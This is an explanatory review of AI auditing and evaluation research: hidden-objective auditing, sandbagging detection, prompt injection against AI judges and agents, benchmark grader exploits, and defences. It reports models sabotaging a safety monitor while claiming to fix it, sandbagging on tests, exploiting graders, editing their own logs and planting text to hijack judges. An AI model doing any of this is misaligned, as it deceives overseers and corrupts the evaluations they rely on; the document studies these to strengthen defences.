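In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), four teams investigated a language model with a secret goal. According to *AuditBench*, three of the teams found the goal. People can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so these exercises produce very few results. AI investigators can start afresh hundreds of times, so researchers can add one tool and measure its effect.

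### Anthropic's auditing agents

In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* presented three AI systems that look for hidden goals and other unwanted tendencies in models.

| Agent | What it does | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Chats with the model, searches its training data, and uses interpretability tools, which read its internal activity | Find the secret goal from the game with human teams | 13% of single runs, 42% with pooling |
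| Evaluation agent | Designs, codes and runs a test for a behaviour that researchers specify | Tell models with the behaviour from models without it | 88% of runs |
| Red-teaming agent | Holds hundreds of probing conversations at once | Discover ten planted behaviours | 7 of 10 |

The investigator tended to stick to its first idea, so Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and had an outer loop combine their findings. This raised the success rate from 13% to 42% without any new access. If each run had an independent 13% chance of success, at least one of four runs would succeed 43% of the time, and at least one of ten would succeed 75% of the time. So if Anthropic ran many more than four investigators, either they often made the same mistakes or the outer loop often failed to pick out the right answer.

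Anthropic found that the interpretability tools and the training data search were key to winning. Outside evaluators often have neither. The researchers also used this game to develop the investigator, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar model. The red-teaming agent's 7 out of 10 depended on a person reviewing the many suspicious conversations it produced.

A later game shows how much that person can matter. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to conceal it, and added two harmless models. When asked to fix a safety monitor that kept running out of memory, one saboteur made the monitor's detection functions return nothing and reported that the service was fixed.

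An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts, but its summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. A researcher who read the highest-scoring transcripts identified all five models correctly within two hours. The auditor had nearly always flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but the evidence was lost when it combined the results. For example, if 1% of transcripts score 9 instead of 2, the average rises by only 0.07.

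### Tools that an investigator uses badly

*AuditBench* allows a more systematic comparison of tools. It planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, including constant flattery, a slight preference for Russia's interests, and a habit of hardcoding the answers to programming tests. It planted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on conversations that showed it and others on 40,000 artificial documents that described it. It then used two methods, one stronger than the other, to train the models not to confess, which produced 56 models in total.

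The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and most set-ups added one further tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each set-up, for a total of 896 runs per set-up.

| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
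| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Text completion with a helper | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text instead of replying in a chat. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message, and prefilling sets the first words of its reply. The helper is a second model that writes many varied prompts for one of these tools, runs them and returns the results. Honesty steering alters the model's internal activity to make its answers more honest.

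The first three tools were useless to the investigator alone and very useful with a helper. The researchers call this a tool-to-agent gap, meaning that a tool can produce good evidence and still not help the agent that has it. A rough formula separates the tool's worth from the agent's use of it:

chance of finding the fault through the tool = c × e × h

Here c is the chance that the agent calls the tool, e is the chance that the output then contains a useful clue, and h is the chance that the agent draws the right conclusion from it. Testing a tool by itself measures only e.

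The researchers found problems with both c and h. The investigator never called text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. In document-trained models, it found only about 15% of the behaviours that the same tool reliably exposed with a helper. If e were 90% and h were 50% (both invented values), a c of one third would give that 15%. With those values, a perfect tool would raise the result to only 17%, while calling the existing tool every time would raise it to 45%.

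A tool can also lead investigators away from checks that would have worked. Investigators that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from Petri. They found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone, but found a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60. Honesty steering made models report faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

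The third problem is drawing the wrong conclusion from good evidence, as the chess judge did when it misread its own tests. One interpretability tool showed that a model was representing the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a strong clue to the hardcoded answers, but investigators kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Petri's summaries explicitly described another model's growing enthusiasm, but investigators mistook it for sycophancy.

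Some of the helper's gain of up to 22.5 points may come from extra samples of the model's behaviour rather than better use of the tools. The 25,000-token limit excluded tool output, so the helper gave the investigator many more samples than the plain tool did. Giving the plain tool the same number would show how much the extra samples mattered.

The gain also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Text completion with a helper succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of document-trained models, which implies an average of about 31% on the conversation-trained ones. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour may write more such documents when it continues raw text, and a fault that arose naturally might not leave that trace. On the conversation-trained models with the stronger training against confessing, no tool raised the success rate by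 more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 lowered it.

Interpretability tools followed a similar pattern. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the weaker training against confessing, but lowered it by almost 4 points on models with the stronger training.

### Reading the logs and code behind a paper

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025), the auditor looked for flaws in research instead of in a model. The researchers studied two systems that plan experiments, run them and write the paper without human help. They looked for four flaws: choosing unsuitable benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, misusing metrics, and trying many methods but reporting only the one that did best on the test data.

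The last flaw can be invisible in a finished paper, because the paper would show only the chosen result. In one experiment, Luo and colleagues gave The AI Scientist v2 five candidate results to choose from. It never chose the one with the worst training and validation scores. But when they swapped the test scores so that this candidate had the best one, the system chose it 49% of the time.

For each flaw, the researchers collected 200 projects, half with the flaw and half without. An auditor using Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the projects first from the paper alone and then from the paper, the logs and the code.

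| Flaw | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code | Flaws caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% | 67% → 87% | 52% → 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 47% → 83% | 56% → 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% | 42% → 76% | 44% → 29% |
| Selective reporting | 53.5% | 70.0% | 32% → 67% | 25% → 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 47% → 78% | 44% → 30% |

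The auditor did little better than guessing when it had only the paper. Logs and code together added almost 23 points, though this comparison can't show how much each contributed. The auditor only read the code, so running it might have helped further.

Planting the flaws probably enlarged the gain in accuracy. Luo and colleagues inserted data leakage and metric misuse by hand because natural examples were rare. To create leakage, they changed the code and altered the logs to match. If they left the paper unchanged, it contained no trace of the flaw, and an auditor who read only the paper had to guess. Accuracy rose by an average of 29.5 points for the two inserted flaws and 15.75 points for the other two. The flaws also differ in kind, so planting may not explain the whole difference, but about 16 points may be the better estimate for natural flaws.

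False alarms remained common. If the four checks make mistakes independently, an auditor with full access would report at least one flaw in about 77% of sound projects.

### Models that underperform on purpose

Developers test models for dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards to apply. A model could escape those safeguards by sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on the tests. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at UK AISI that tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging.

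The red team trained two of five models to do badly unless the prompt contained a secret trigger, which let the team prove that the models had the ability. Cedar imitated the mistakes of a much smaller model on many tasks, while Oak did so only on hacking challenges. The other three were harmless, but two had distracting habits: Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning. Yew was a copy of the small model with extra layers that did nothing.

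The blue team first spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes trained to detect deception. It then had 80 more hours in which it could also train the models. The table shows how likely the team thought each model was to be sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | Before training access | After training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
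| Oak | Sandbags on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

A correct verdict required at least 90% for a sandbagging model and at most 50% for a harmless one. By this standard, the team got one model right in the first phase and two in the second. Calling all five harmless would have got three right. (The team may have exaggerated its confidence, because only confident accusations could win.)

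Reading transcripts failed to expose Cedar because Cedar copied the mistakes of a real, weaker model, so nothing looked deliberate. The team wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Changing the prompts also misled the team, because harmless models often improved as much as the sandbagging ones, even with prompts unrelated to the task. The probes pointed to Cedar, but the team didn't trust them, partly because double negatives also triggered the probes.

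The most effective method was to train a model on a single correct solution to one of the test's problems and then give it the test again. Cedar's scores rose sharply, most of all on the tasks where it had been sandbagging most. The team ran out of time during the game to try the method on Oak's hacking challenges, and its suspicion of Oak fell. After the game, the researchers found that the method raised Oak's score on those challenges by about 35 points. The team's earlier verdict on Oak was also partly luck, since the results it found most suspicious came from a set of reasoning tasks where Oak was not sandbagging.

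This method also produced false alarms. Baobab improved by 10 points on difficult science questions after seeing one solution, though it had never been hiding anything. In noughts and crosses, the opponent always played the same way, so most models could score almost perfectly by copying the winning game.

In the most revealing false alarm, the blue team gave Yew a 95% chance of sandbagging, even though it had the same small model, under its real name, as a trusted reference. Yew's extra layers made it look like a larger model, so the team took ordinary incompetence, such as repeating a command that had already failed, as a sign of deceit. An AI agent that read Baobab's transcripts was just as suspicious, suggesting that an accuracy of 49.9% might be deliberate because it was so close to 50%.

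### Which added access raised detection

| Study | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Added logs and code to the paper | 47% → 78% of flaws caught |
| Taylor and colleagues | Added training to transcripts, prompts and probes | 1 → 2 of 5 models judged correctly |
| *AuditBench* | Added plain text completion to chat | 35.5% → about 35% of runs |
| *AuditBench* | Added text completion with a helper to chat | 35.5% → 58.0% of runs |
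| Anthropic | Pooled many investigations | 13% → 42% |
| Treutlein and colleagues | Added a person who read the worst transcripts | 1 → 3 of 3 saboteurs found |

The sizes of these gains aren't directly comparable. An investigator in *AuditBench* had ten guesses and was never given a harmless model, while Luo and colleagues' auditor had to give a single yes-or-no answer. The UK AISI result comes from only five models and one blue team.

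New access clearly raised detection only in the first two rows, and the improvement in the second involves a single model. In the last three, the investigators already had most of what they needed. The helper used a tool that the investigator could have used itself, pooling added more investigations of the same kind, and the person read transcripts that the automated auditor had already scored. A better search may therefore help more than another tool when an investigator can already sample a model freely, but an auditor that has only a finished paper needs the logs and code first.

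### Planted faults and natural ones

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether interpretability tools that had helped in auditing games would also help with behaviour that nobody had planted. They collected odd behaviours from ordinary use of models, such as a coding error that seemed to come from misleading parameter names. To test a possible cause, they edited the prompt and sampled 30 new responses. They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict from the original transcript whether a given edit would change the behaviour.

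Some predictors could also use one of three interpretability tools up to five times. None did better than a predictor that only read the transcript. The tools usually identified the behaviour and the suspected cause, but these were mostly visible in the transcript already, and the tools almost never indicated whether that cause produced the behaviour. A tool's success on planted faults is therefore weak evidence that it will help with natural ones. This result doesn't refute the earlier successes, because explaining a visible behaviour is a different task from discovering a hidden one.

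Planted faults can be unusually easy or unusually hard to find. Given the opening words "The next time I'm deployed", one of Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs continued with a plan to insert vulnerabilities. The researchers suspect this disclosure was a side effect of their training method. The underperformance in UK AISI's models was harder to find because the red team trained it in directly, so the models never had to plan it in their written reasoning, where an auditor might have seen it. A model that developed this behavior on its own might reveal its plan, or it might adapt to the auditor's methods and be even harder to catch.

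Investigators in a game also know that somebody has probably hidden something. This keeps them searching when an ordinary auditor might stop, but it also makes innocent behaviour look suspicious, as it did with Yew. Faults are probably rarer in real work. If one project in ten contained a given flaw and Luo and colleagues' auditor kept its overall error rates, only about 22% of its accusations would be correct.

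## Attack tests against evaluators that read and run what the agent made

The investigators in those auditing games had to find something hidden, but nobody had set traps in the material they examined. An agent being judged could leave text that steers the judge, or code that interferes with the judge's tools. Each ability given to the judge adds to its attack surface, meaning the places where an attacker can act on a system.

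| What the judge does | What this exposes | Example with the customer database |
|---|---|---|
| Reads files and tool output | Planted text can pass for an instruction (prompt injection) | A note in the project folder tells reviewers that someone has already approved the deletions |
| Runs the agent's code | The code can reach the judge's machine, passwords and scoring files | The matching script overwrites the judge's list of failed checks |
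| Queries or operates the environment | The agent can arrange the state for inspection | The agent slightly alters each duplicate email address so that none appears twice |
| Questions the agent | The agent can argue its case and learn the criteria | A question about repeated addresses reveals what the judge counts |
| Replays the run | The agent's commands run again, this time on the judge's copy | A replayed command contacts the real mailing service |
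| Changes anything | The judge's own mistakes can do damage, even without an attack | The judge merges two real customers while testing a button |

Planted text can also mislead a judge that reads only the transcript, because the agent writes much of the transcript. Tools increase the amount of such text the judge reads and give a hijacked judge more ways to do harm. If the judge can only return a verdict, the worst it can do is return the wrong one. With a database password and a network connection, it could delete customer records or send them to a stranger. You et al. list tool misuse and unintended side effects alongside prompt injection as dangers of giving judges such access.

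### An automated audit of ten benchmarks

Running an agent's code is the best-documented danger, because most coding benchmarks do it, usually without an AI judge. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, which uses a coding agent to look for ways to score well on a benchmark without doing its tasks.

BenchJack first maps where the grader handles anything that the tested agent can influence. It then checks those places for eight types of flaw drawn from past incidents. Finally, it builds an exploit and runs it through the benchmark's official entry point. The exploit may use only the information and actions available to a tested model.

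The system reported 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks, and its exploits got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. In SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real programming problems, a submission could include a small file that made the test software report every test as passed. The table shows the number of main flaws behind the exploits. The numbers add up to more than ten because four benchmarks had two each.

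| Type of flaw | Benchmarks where it was a main flaw |
|---|---|
| The agent and the grader share an environment | 4 |
| The grader trusts output that the agent can influence | 4 |
| The agent can reach the answers | 2 |
| The grader executes material that the agent controls | 2 |
| The grader matches text too loosely | 1 |
| The scoring logic has gaps | 1 |
| Planted text can sway an AI judge | 0 |
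| The agent has more permissions than it needs | 0 |

An AI judge was therefore not the main weak point in any of the ten benchmarks. This is poor evidence that AI judges are safe, because only one of them, WebArena, is described as using an AI judge. The WebArena exploit relied on leaked answers and loose text matching, so it didn't need to fool the judge. Wang and colleagues did find judge-injection flaws, but rated them among the less severe.

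BenchJack shows what an attacker could do, which may differ from what agents usually do. But some agents exploit graders without being told to. Wang and colleagues cite a finding by METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this in more than 30% of evaluation runs.

The researchers also had a coding agent repair the benchmarks. Its patches stopped almost all of the original exploits, but BenchJack then found new ones, and the share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. Further rounds of repair brought that share below 10% on all four, and to zero on two. Patches did little for benchmarks whose basic design was unsafe, such as those that ran the agent and the grader in the same process. A judge that runs an agent's code in the judge's own working environment has much the same design.

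### How often planted text takes over an agent

The largest measurements of prompt injection come from agents doing ordinary work, such as sorting email or fixing code. A tool-using judge is a similar system that reads similar material, but applying the measured rates to judges is an inference.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took a specified harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final reply. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

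These rates are per attempt. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need 139 for a 50% chance of success against the most resistant model and eight against the least resistant. The researchers describe their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. But the average includes many inexperienced attackers, so an expert might do better. An agent being evaluated may know less about its evaluator than these participants knew about their targets, but it can often write whole files instead of filling one fixed slot.

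In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested agents on longer terminal tasks, planting instructions in files, file names, settings and command output. Across 19 models and 26,220 runs without added defences, attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time according to an AI judge and 15.4% according to programmatic checks. By the judge's count, GPT-5 followed the planted instructions in 26.3% of its runs and GPT-5.4 in 12.6%. GPT-5 often treated the instructions as a normal part of the job and also finished the user's task. An AI evaluator might likewise treat a planted note about grading as a normal part of its job.

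The software around the model also affects whether an attack works. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated 456 successful attacks with the same models running in Claude Code or Codex CLI, two widely used coding tools, only 22.4% worked again. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) reports attack success rates from 10.7% to 29.6% for five models on a live machine with working email, chat and file access.

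### Attacks on judges and reviewers

Some studies have attacked models that judge what they read. *LongPIBench* (2026), whose tasks include code review, reports that a simple planted instruction achieved the attacker's goal in 27% to 75% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 9% to 27% without an attack. Text that posed as an authority succeeded in 86% to 94% of cases.

Newer models may resist plain instructions better. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus as judges, both now old models, succeeded 25.3% to 45.7% of the time, and the highest rate for any model was 73.8%. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) planted text in research papers that had received low scores. The text strongly inflated the scores from several AI reviewers but had a much smaller effect on GPT-5.4.

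Attacks can also work without instructions. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) rewrote the reasoning of web agents to make their work look better, without changing their actions. This raised the rate at which judges passed failed runs by 20 to 30 percentage points. A judge trained to ignore planted commands could still accept a false account of the work.

Few studies have directly tested judges that can inspect files themselves. The closest is *Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which sets agents six tasks in building AI systems, such as training a language model. In its separate security study, three models wrote plans for cheating and a fourth carried them out. The tasks ran in Harbor, a common evaluation framework, with an AI judge that followed a checklist and inspected every file the agent left behind.

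Attacks still succeeded on all six tasks, in three ways:

- The agent broke a rule and then edited its own log, so the judge read a record without the evidence.
- The agent's code ran during grading and changed the judge's instructions or bypassed the judge.
- The agent hid nothing, but left an innocent explanation for its suspicious work in files that the judge had to read, and the judge accepted it.

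A more sceptical judge might have rejected the innocent explanations, but it could have done much less about a well-edited log, which would have contained nothing suspicious. The published examples are a selection of attacks that worked, so they don't show how many others the judge stopped. The attacking model had also been told to cheat, but in an informal run another agent broke the rules without being told to, by testing its work on models it wasn't allowed to use.

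In *INFUSE*, GPT-4o-mini judged recorded agent runs. As an agent, the same model had followed planted instructions in about a third of its runs. Its verdicts as a judge scored 0.53 for agreement with human reviewers (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), compared with 0.92 for a committee of three models. It tended to miss successful attacks. Planted text may have caused some of these misses, but the study doesn't establish whether it did.

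### When attacks cancel the gain from tools

Suppose a judge without tools catches 60% of bad runs and a judge with tools catches 80%. If the agent hijacks the tool-using judge in a share h of the bad runs and always passes when it does, the judge catches 0.8(1 − h) of them. At h = 25%, this is back to 60% and the gain is gone. In general, if detection rises from d₀ to d₁, the break-even rate is

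h* = 1 − d₀/d₁

The same formula gives a break-even rate for some of the earlier comparisons.

| Comparison | Faults caught, without → with added access | Break-even hijack rate |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, logs and code behind papers | 47% → 78% | 40% |
| Hebbar and colleagues, chess commentary | 51.7% → 79.3% (15 → 23 of 29 errors) | 35% |
| Shi and colleagues, Excel, GPT-5-mini | 63% → 91% | 31% |
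| Shi and colleagues, Postgres, GPT-5-mini | 54% → 65% | 17% |
| Shi and colleagues, files, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50% → 51% | 2% |

If judges were as vulnerable as the average agent in *INFUSE* and every bad run contained an attack, detection in the 60-to-80 example would be about 64%, so most of the gain would disappear. For DeepSeek, the loss would be many times larger than its tiny gain on files.

The calculation assumes that the judge without tools can't be hijacked, but the comparison depends on how much hijacking risk the tools add. If planted text in the transcript already hijacks the judge without tools 10% of the time, that judge catches only 54% of bad runs, and the tool-using judge catches more until its own hijack rate reaches 32.5%.

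Attacks may also be rare. If one bad run in ten contains an attack that always works, and the tool-using judge catches 80% of the others, which contain only honest mistakes, it still catches 72% of bad runs overall. But it catches none of the runs with attacks, so a developer worried about deception would need to measure detection on those runs separately.

The formula also counts each hijack as one lost verdict, although code that changes a shared scoring file could alter many. Detection rates don't measure the harm done when a judge leaks customer data.

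### Defences and the attacks they answer

| Attack | Defence | Test result |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions planted in files | Warn the model not to follow them | Success fell from 58.2% to 14.3% on a selected set of attacks (Nguyen and colleagues) |
| False or persuasive explanations | Withhold the agent's prose | No direct test, but *Gaming the Judge* shows how much the prose can mislead |
| Code that tampers with grading | Run it on a separate machine without the answers | Blocked 75% of attempts by attackers who knew the design (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Agent?*) |
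| Edited logs | Keep a log that the agent can't reach | Caught every such attack tried (Zhou and colleagues) |
| Programs left running to interfere later | Stop everything, then check a snapshot | Stopping all processes caught every such attack tried (Zhou and colleagues) |
| A hijacked judge that misuses its tools | Read-only access, or approval before each action | Filtering and approval stopped every harmful action tested in one set-up (Zhao and colleagues) |
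| Questions that reveal the criteria | Question a saved copy that has no tools, then discard it | No direct test |

Moving the tests to a separate environment may not be enough to stop attacks. Houlamy and colleagues cite work by Zeng and colleagues, who put the grader in a clean, separate container (an isolated environment on a shared computer) and repeatedly strengthened it. The strongest attacker that could read the grader's code still succeeded in 63% of its attempts. The grader still produced its verdict in the same place the agent's code ran.

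Houlamy and colleagues therefore built SplitBench, which separates running the tests from judging the results. In one task, the agent extends a small programming language so that a certain expression returns "ace". The test machine receives the expression and reports what the agent's program returns, while a trusted grader elsewhere holds the expected answer. Code that takes over the test machine can send back any result, but it passes only if that result matches the expected answer.

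AI agents converted 180 of 202 existing tasks to this design, and the new graders gave the same result as the old ones on 98.7% of attempts. The original graders accepted 230 of 429 attacks written during the conversion. SplitBench accepted none, partly because the researchers admitted a converted task only after it rejected its attacks. The 75% in the table is better evidence because those attackers could read all the grading code except the answers. Most of the successful attempts exploited weak tests in the original tasks, and none exploited a flaw in SplitBench itself.

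Results sent back from the test machine can also be dangerous. In one converted task, the grader reserved memory based on a number reported by the submission, so a huge number could have crashed the grader's machine. SplitBench limits the size and format of everything it accepts. An AI judge would benefit from similar limits, because a field that can hold only a number leaves little room for planted text.

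Without a snapshot, a program the agent left running could change the database between two of the judge's queries. Using a snapshot also protects the real customers from the judge's mistakes. SplitBench uses a fresh copy for each test, after the researchers found a task in which the first half of a submission could replace the second half before the second half was tested. *CWE-bench* (2026), which concerns security repairs, likewise gives each AI judge its own copy of the code to inspect.

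A snapshot keeps whatever the agent staged before it stopped. If the agent altered duplicate email addresses to look distinct, they will look distinct in the copy too. The judge could find the duplicates by comparing the table with a backup from before the run, or by running checks the agent couldn't predict. SplitBench makes its random-input tests unpredictable by generating the inputs from a secret seed.

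*Read-only access and approval.* The judge in *Stealth Apart, Harm Together* (2026) reads the files from a run, writes its verdict to a single file and has no network access. The study doesn't test how well these limits protect the judge, but they should keep it from deleting the customer table or sending it anywhere, even if planted text changes its verdict.

Some judges need to act, for example to press the "Merge" button. Zhao and colleagues' defence filters what the model reads and then checks each proposed action before it runs, blocking suspicious ones or asking a person. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the defence stopped every harmful action in their tests and interrupted only 1% of 899 tool calls during ordinary work. They designed it for their own benchmark and caution against treating it as general protection.

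*Programmatic checks for decisive facts.* If a script counts duplicate addresses, a note saying that there are none can't change the count. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) uses scripts wherever the result is definite. For free text, a script extracts one field, such as the body of an email, and an AI judge answers a yes-or-no question about that field without seeing the rest of the run. Text planted in the field could still influence that answer, but it couldn't affect the other checks.

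For the customer database, scripts could compare the table with the backup and list every deletion without a matching record. The AI judge would then decide only the unclear cases, such as whether two records for Maria Lopez belong to the same person. But the attacks on SplitBench showed that an agent can pass a weak scripted test without solving the task.

*Withholding prose.* The judge could reach a first verdict from the database alone and read the agent's closing message afterwards. It would still see any admission of failure, which is useful evidence, but a confident message would be less likely to bias its interpretation of the data. This would not have stopped all the planted explanations in *Singularity-Bench*, since some were in files that the judge had to inspect. Code comments and file names are prose too, and removing them all could make honest work harder to understand.

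In *INFUSE*, warnings reduced the attack success rate to 14.3%, measured on a small set of attacks on tasks where agents were especially vulnerable. Labeling outside text reduced the rate to 25.7%, rephrasing that text reduced it to 41.9%, and two ready-made safety filters left it at about 44%. The warnings also affected ordinary work. One model's task completion rate fell by 16.9 percentage points, while another's rose by 42.4.

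Attackers might do better once they know about a defence. Dziemian and colleagues note that adaptive attacks have easily beaten defences with a reported attack success rate of zero. This caution also applies to Breakwater, the extension of Harbor that Zhou and colleagues built after their attacks succeeded. It uses the external log and process stopping, and adds checks for replaced software, limits on calls to outside models, and a restricted container for running the agent's code. It caught every attack they tested, but they had designed it with those attacks in mind.

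### Training against the judge's verdict

Training can make a rare attack common even if the agent never plans it. Suppose developers collect many runs, keep those that the judge passes, and train the next version to imitate them. If ordinary attempts pass 50% of the time and attempts that use a trick to fool the judge pass 90% of the time, each round multiplies the odds of the trick by 1.8. A trick that starts in one run in 1,000 would appear in more than half of all runs after 12 rounds.

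The pressure is greater on hard tasks. If ordinary attempts pass only 5% of the time and a trick works 20% of the time, the odds that the agent uses the trick quadruple each round, and it would appear in more than half of attempts after five rounds. A hijack rate that seems tolerable in a single evaluation may therefore be far too high for a judge that supplies rewards. Real training is less tidy, and developers may notice and remove the trick, but the pressure still favors it.

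Giving a judge tools can also make hijacking it relatively more attractive, because ordinary bad work passes less often. Suppose ordinary bad work passes a judge without tools 40% of the time and a judge with tools 20% of the time, while a hijack passes either judge 90% of the time. A hijack is then 2.25 times as likely to pass as ordinary bad work when the judge has no tools, and 4.5 times as likely when it has them. Developers still have reason to use the judge with tools, because it gives a stronger incentive to do good work, but they also have more reason to protect it from hijacks.

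You et al. warn that rewards based on a judge's verdicts may reinforce its systematic errors, and *Gaming the Judge* raises the same concern about persuasive reasoning. Neither measures how quickly this happens with a tool-using judge. Developers could look for it by having scripts or people check a random sample of passed runs, without using those verdicts in training. If the judge's pass rate keeps rising while the pass rate in that sample does not, the agent has probably learned to exploit the judge.

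## Reviewers in service and incident reports

AI companies already use AI evaluators on everyday work, where a wrong verdict can let a serious bug into a product or stop an engineer for no reason. Some review finished code, and others, called approvers, decide whether an agent may take an action it has proposed. Most published figures on these evaluators come from the companies that make them.

### OpenAI's code reviewer

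Programmers usually propose a change as a pull request, which shows the lines they want to add or remove. Most earlier AI reviewers read only those lines and perhaps some surrounding code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer at OpenAI that can also open any file in the project and run code. Its predecessor, CriticGPT (2024), handled simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for everyday use.

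Suppose a programmer changes a function in the customer database to return a customer's email address instead of an ID number. The changed lines may look fine, but the invoicing code elsewhere still expects the number. A reviewer with access to the whole project can search for every place that uses the function and run the invoicing code to see whether it fails.

The best evidence on the effect of access comes from GPT-5 without special training for code review. It caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole project and run code than when it saw only the change. Training a model for code review improved the results further, so comparing the trained reviewer with a GPT-5 that lacks both the training and the access would overstate the effect of access. The researchers added both kinds of access at once, so the test doesn't show how much running code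 contributed.

People rated the reviewers' comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. The raters could judge whether a comment was correct and important. But nobody had a full list of the faults in that code, so the ratings can't show what share of the faults each reviewer missed.

OpenAI deliberately accepts some missed faults, because programmers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. Trębacz and colleagues want each comment to maximise

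P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

where the C terms are the cost that a correct comment saves, the cost of checking the comment and the extra cost of a false alarm. Suppose that checking takes 5 minutes and a false alarm costs another 10. A comment about a bug that would waste an hour is worth making if it has more than about a 21% chance of being right. A comment about a flaw that would waste 5 minutes only breaks even if it is certain to be right. On GitHub, the reviewer flags only problems in the top two priority levels, according to OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*.

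By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI. Authors changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. This rate isn't the same as precision, since an author may ignore a correct comment or make a needless change to satisfy a wrong one. It also leaves out every fault the reviewer missed. OpenAI says that fewer accepted changes now need later bug fixes. That is more relevant to missed faults, but better code-writing models could also have caused the drop.

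### When the author and reviewer are the same model

OpenAI's code writer and code reviewer are the same model given different tasks, so they may share blind spots. If the model wrongly treats a library function's results as ordered, it could write code with that error and then miss it in review. Running the code could expose the error, but only if the reviewer tests for it.

A model may also judge its own work too generously, as each judge in the chess study seemed to do. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), which tests Claude 5.5 models as reviewers, lists this as a possible weakness of its analysis, because models from the same family classified the reviews.

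Trębacz and colleagues looked for such a problem in two ways. In ordinary use, authors changed their code after 46% of the reviewer's comments when Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had written the entire pull request, compared with 53% when a person had written it. OpenAI considers the reviewer similarly effective on both. The gap could mean that the reviewer's comments on Codex's code are slightly worse, or that people who hand a task to an agent are less willing to revise the result.

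The other test varied how much computation the reviewer could use. The reviewer found a large share of the known serious problems even with a small budget, but it consistently found more of them in human-written code than in model-written code. Its recall on model-written code also fell faster as the budget shrank. One possible reason is that the model that wrote the code had already removed the mistakes it could easily recognise, leaving harder ones for the reviewer.

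The known problems were ones that an earlier AI reviewer had commented on and people had confirmed. Suppose some code has 100 faults, the earlier reviewer found 60, and the new one finds 54 of those. Its measured recall is 90%, but if it finds none of the other 40, its true recall is 54%. The test can't show this difference because it doesn't count faults that both reviewers missed, which matters most if the models tend to miss the same faults.

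### Auto-review

Codex normally works in a sandbox, which limits the files it can change and blocks network access. It has to ask permission to do anything outside those limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that answers these requests in the user's place.

The company illustrates this with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from internal use:

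| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, so needed no review | 9,280 |
| Auto-review approved | 713 |
| Auto-review denied, and Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Auto-review denied, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Without Auto-review, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone. The snapshot therefore shows how much time the system can save, but it provides little evidence about safety. The seven denials are equally consistent with the reviewer having approved one of eight dangerous requests or 23 of 30. Someone would have to check the 713 approvals to find out how many were dangerous.

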